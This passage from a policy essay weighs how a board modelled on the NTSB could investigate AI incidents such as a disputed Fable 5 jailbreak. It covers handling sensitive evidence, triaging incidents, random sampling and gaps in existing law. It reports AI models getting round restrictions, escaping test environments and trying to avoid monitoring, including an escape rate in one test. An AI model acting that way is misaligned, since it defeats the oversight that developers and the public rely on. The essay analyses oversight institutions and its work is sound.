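Companies also object that the evidence is too sensitive to publish. A 19,000-page docket on a jailbreak could contain a working attack, private conversations and details of how a company trains its models.

The NTSB faces a milder form of this problem. The law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. It also protects trade secrets. An AI board could publish the number of attempts, the success rates, the comparison with other models and a timeline, but withhold the prompts. The GAO did roughly this with its tests of four chatbots. Readers would have to trust the board about whatever it left out, but the board would have no product to defend and could let a second laboratory check the withheld evidence.

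Intelligence is harder to handle. If the suspicion that a China-linked group had used the Fable 5 jailbreak came from an intercepted message, no board could publish the message. Officials could show it to board members with security clearances, who could then state publicly whether it supported the suspicion. Their statement would be weaker evidence than the message itself, but considerably stronger than an unnamed official's word.

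### Tens of thousands of incidents

The number of incidents looks like the most practical objection. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of them in September 2026. The incidents included models getting round restrictions, escaping from test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. No board could investigate that many cases, and the NTSB took a year to investigate a single collision.

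The total is less daunting than it looks, because it included failed attempts, most of the incidents had done no known harm outside the companies, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test whose task could not be solved any other way. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a small percentage is a large number.

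Aviation handles similar numbers with two systems. NASA runs a confidential service that receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others, and looks for patterns in them. The NTSB investigates accidents and gives most of its effort to a few. Croxton and colleagues modeled their hub partly on NASA's service. The hub could therefore collect reports while Markey's board picks cases to investigate.

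Choosing which incidents to investigate is harder. For ordinary cyberattacks, a threshold of $20 million in losses would produce roughly 50 investigations in five years, which a modest staff could manage. But a dollar threshold would miss many of the disputed AI incidents. The Medicare portal breach seems to have cost little, and the Fable 5 jailbreak had caused no confirmed harm when the government acted on it. It might be better to investigate every case in which an AI system seriously harmed someone outside the company, or in which the government restricted a model and the developer disputed the reason.

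The board should also examine a random sample of the incidents that companies call minor, since companies would otherwise decide what it sees. Suppose a developer lists 30,000 minor incidents, and investigators check 300 at random and find nothing serious. They could then be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the list is serious, because if 1% were, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Since 1% of the list is still 300 incidents, sampling can show that a company's labels are mostly accurate, but it cannot rule out a rare disaster among them.

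### Would existing law be enough?

Republicans at the December hearing doubted that Congress needed to do anything new. Eric Burlison of Missouri first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and warned that a regulation would take two or three years to write, by which time AI would look entirely different. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that incidents like the one at Hugging Face "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the test environment, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He wanted agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use the laws they already have.

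Chilson is right about the human decisions, and the point usefully corrects talk of rogue machines. An investigator is still needed to find out which people decided what. A prosecutor can do that only while looking for an offence. Johnson notes that the main American law against hacking requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and that in many of these cases nobody asked the agent to break in. If no crime took place, a prosecutor has no reason to continue, even if everyone else could learn a lot from the investigation.

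Burlison's warning about slow rules applies less to an investigator than to a regulator. The NTSB writes no rules, and its methods for investigating crashes do not become obsolete when a new aircraft appears. His worry about the speed of Congress is harder to answer, because Congress would have to create the board.

### What each design could have done in June 2026

Unlike a court, a body with the NTSB's powers could have started investigating after the order of 12 June without waiting for somebody to sue. It could have demanded Amazon's prompts, Anthropic's logs and models, and the official risk evaluation that Jeffrey Kessler later cited to Congress. It could also have tried the technique on tasks that weaker models cannot do, and asked everyone on the calls whether Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem.

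A neutral investigator in the Fable 5 case would have had to move faster than the NTSB usually does. The NTSB made an urgent recommendation about helicopter routes 41 days after the collision near Washington, which was quick by its standards. On the same timetable, the investigator's first recommendation on Fable 5 would have arrived on 23 July, more than three weeks after the controls ended. The investigator could have published basic facts sooner, as the NTSB often does within days of a crash, but it could not have overruled the Commerce Department.

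Markey's board might not have been able to investigate the Amazon case. As Johnson describes it, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including hacks that were narrowly averted. Amazon's researchers were testing a model on code they had chosen, and no agent attacked anything. Even the attack on Hugging Face would qualify only if the company counted as critical infrastructure. The board could also look at weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight, so its chair might have justified an investigation of the Amazon case on those grounds. A clearer rule would let the board examine any disputed restriction on a model.

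The Cyber Safety Review Board could have asked for the same documents, but Amazon was keeping its discussions with the government private and could have declined to provide them. The board would probably not have held a review if the president and the homeland security secretary had not wanted one. Its Microsoft review took about seven months, so a similar one that began in June would still be unfinished in December. It might eventually have produced a valuable comparison of what each side said in public with what its own records showed.

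The scientists' hub would have been most useful before the dispute started. Amazon could have filed its report there on 11 June instead of phoning officials, and NIST staff could have asked that evening for the prompts and for the results from other models. That might have calmed things down, or the staff might have agreed that the finding was alarming. Once the order was issued, the hub would have had no power to demand anything from either side and no obvious role in settling the dispute. Warner's board would have included people chosen by agency heads, some of whom may have supported the order.

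Eighteen days was too short for a full investigation. The government would have benefited from a small on-call technical team that could start within hours, test a reported jailbreak on a few other models and publish a page of results in less than a week. A slower inquiry could then have handled the rest. CAISI already had most of what such a team needs, including access to the models and experience testing Fable 5's safeguards, but it was part of the department that had issued the order.
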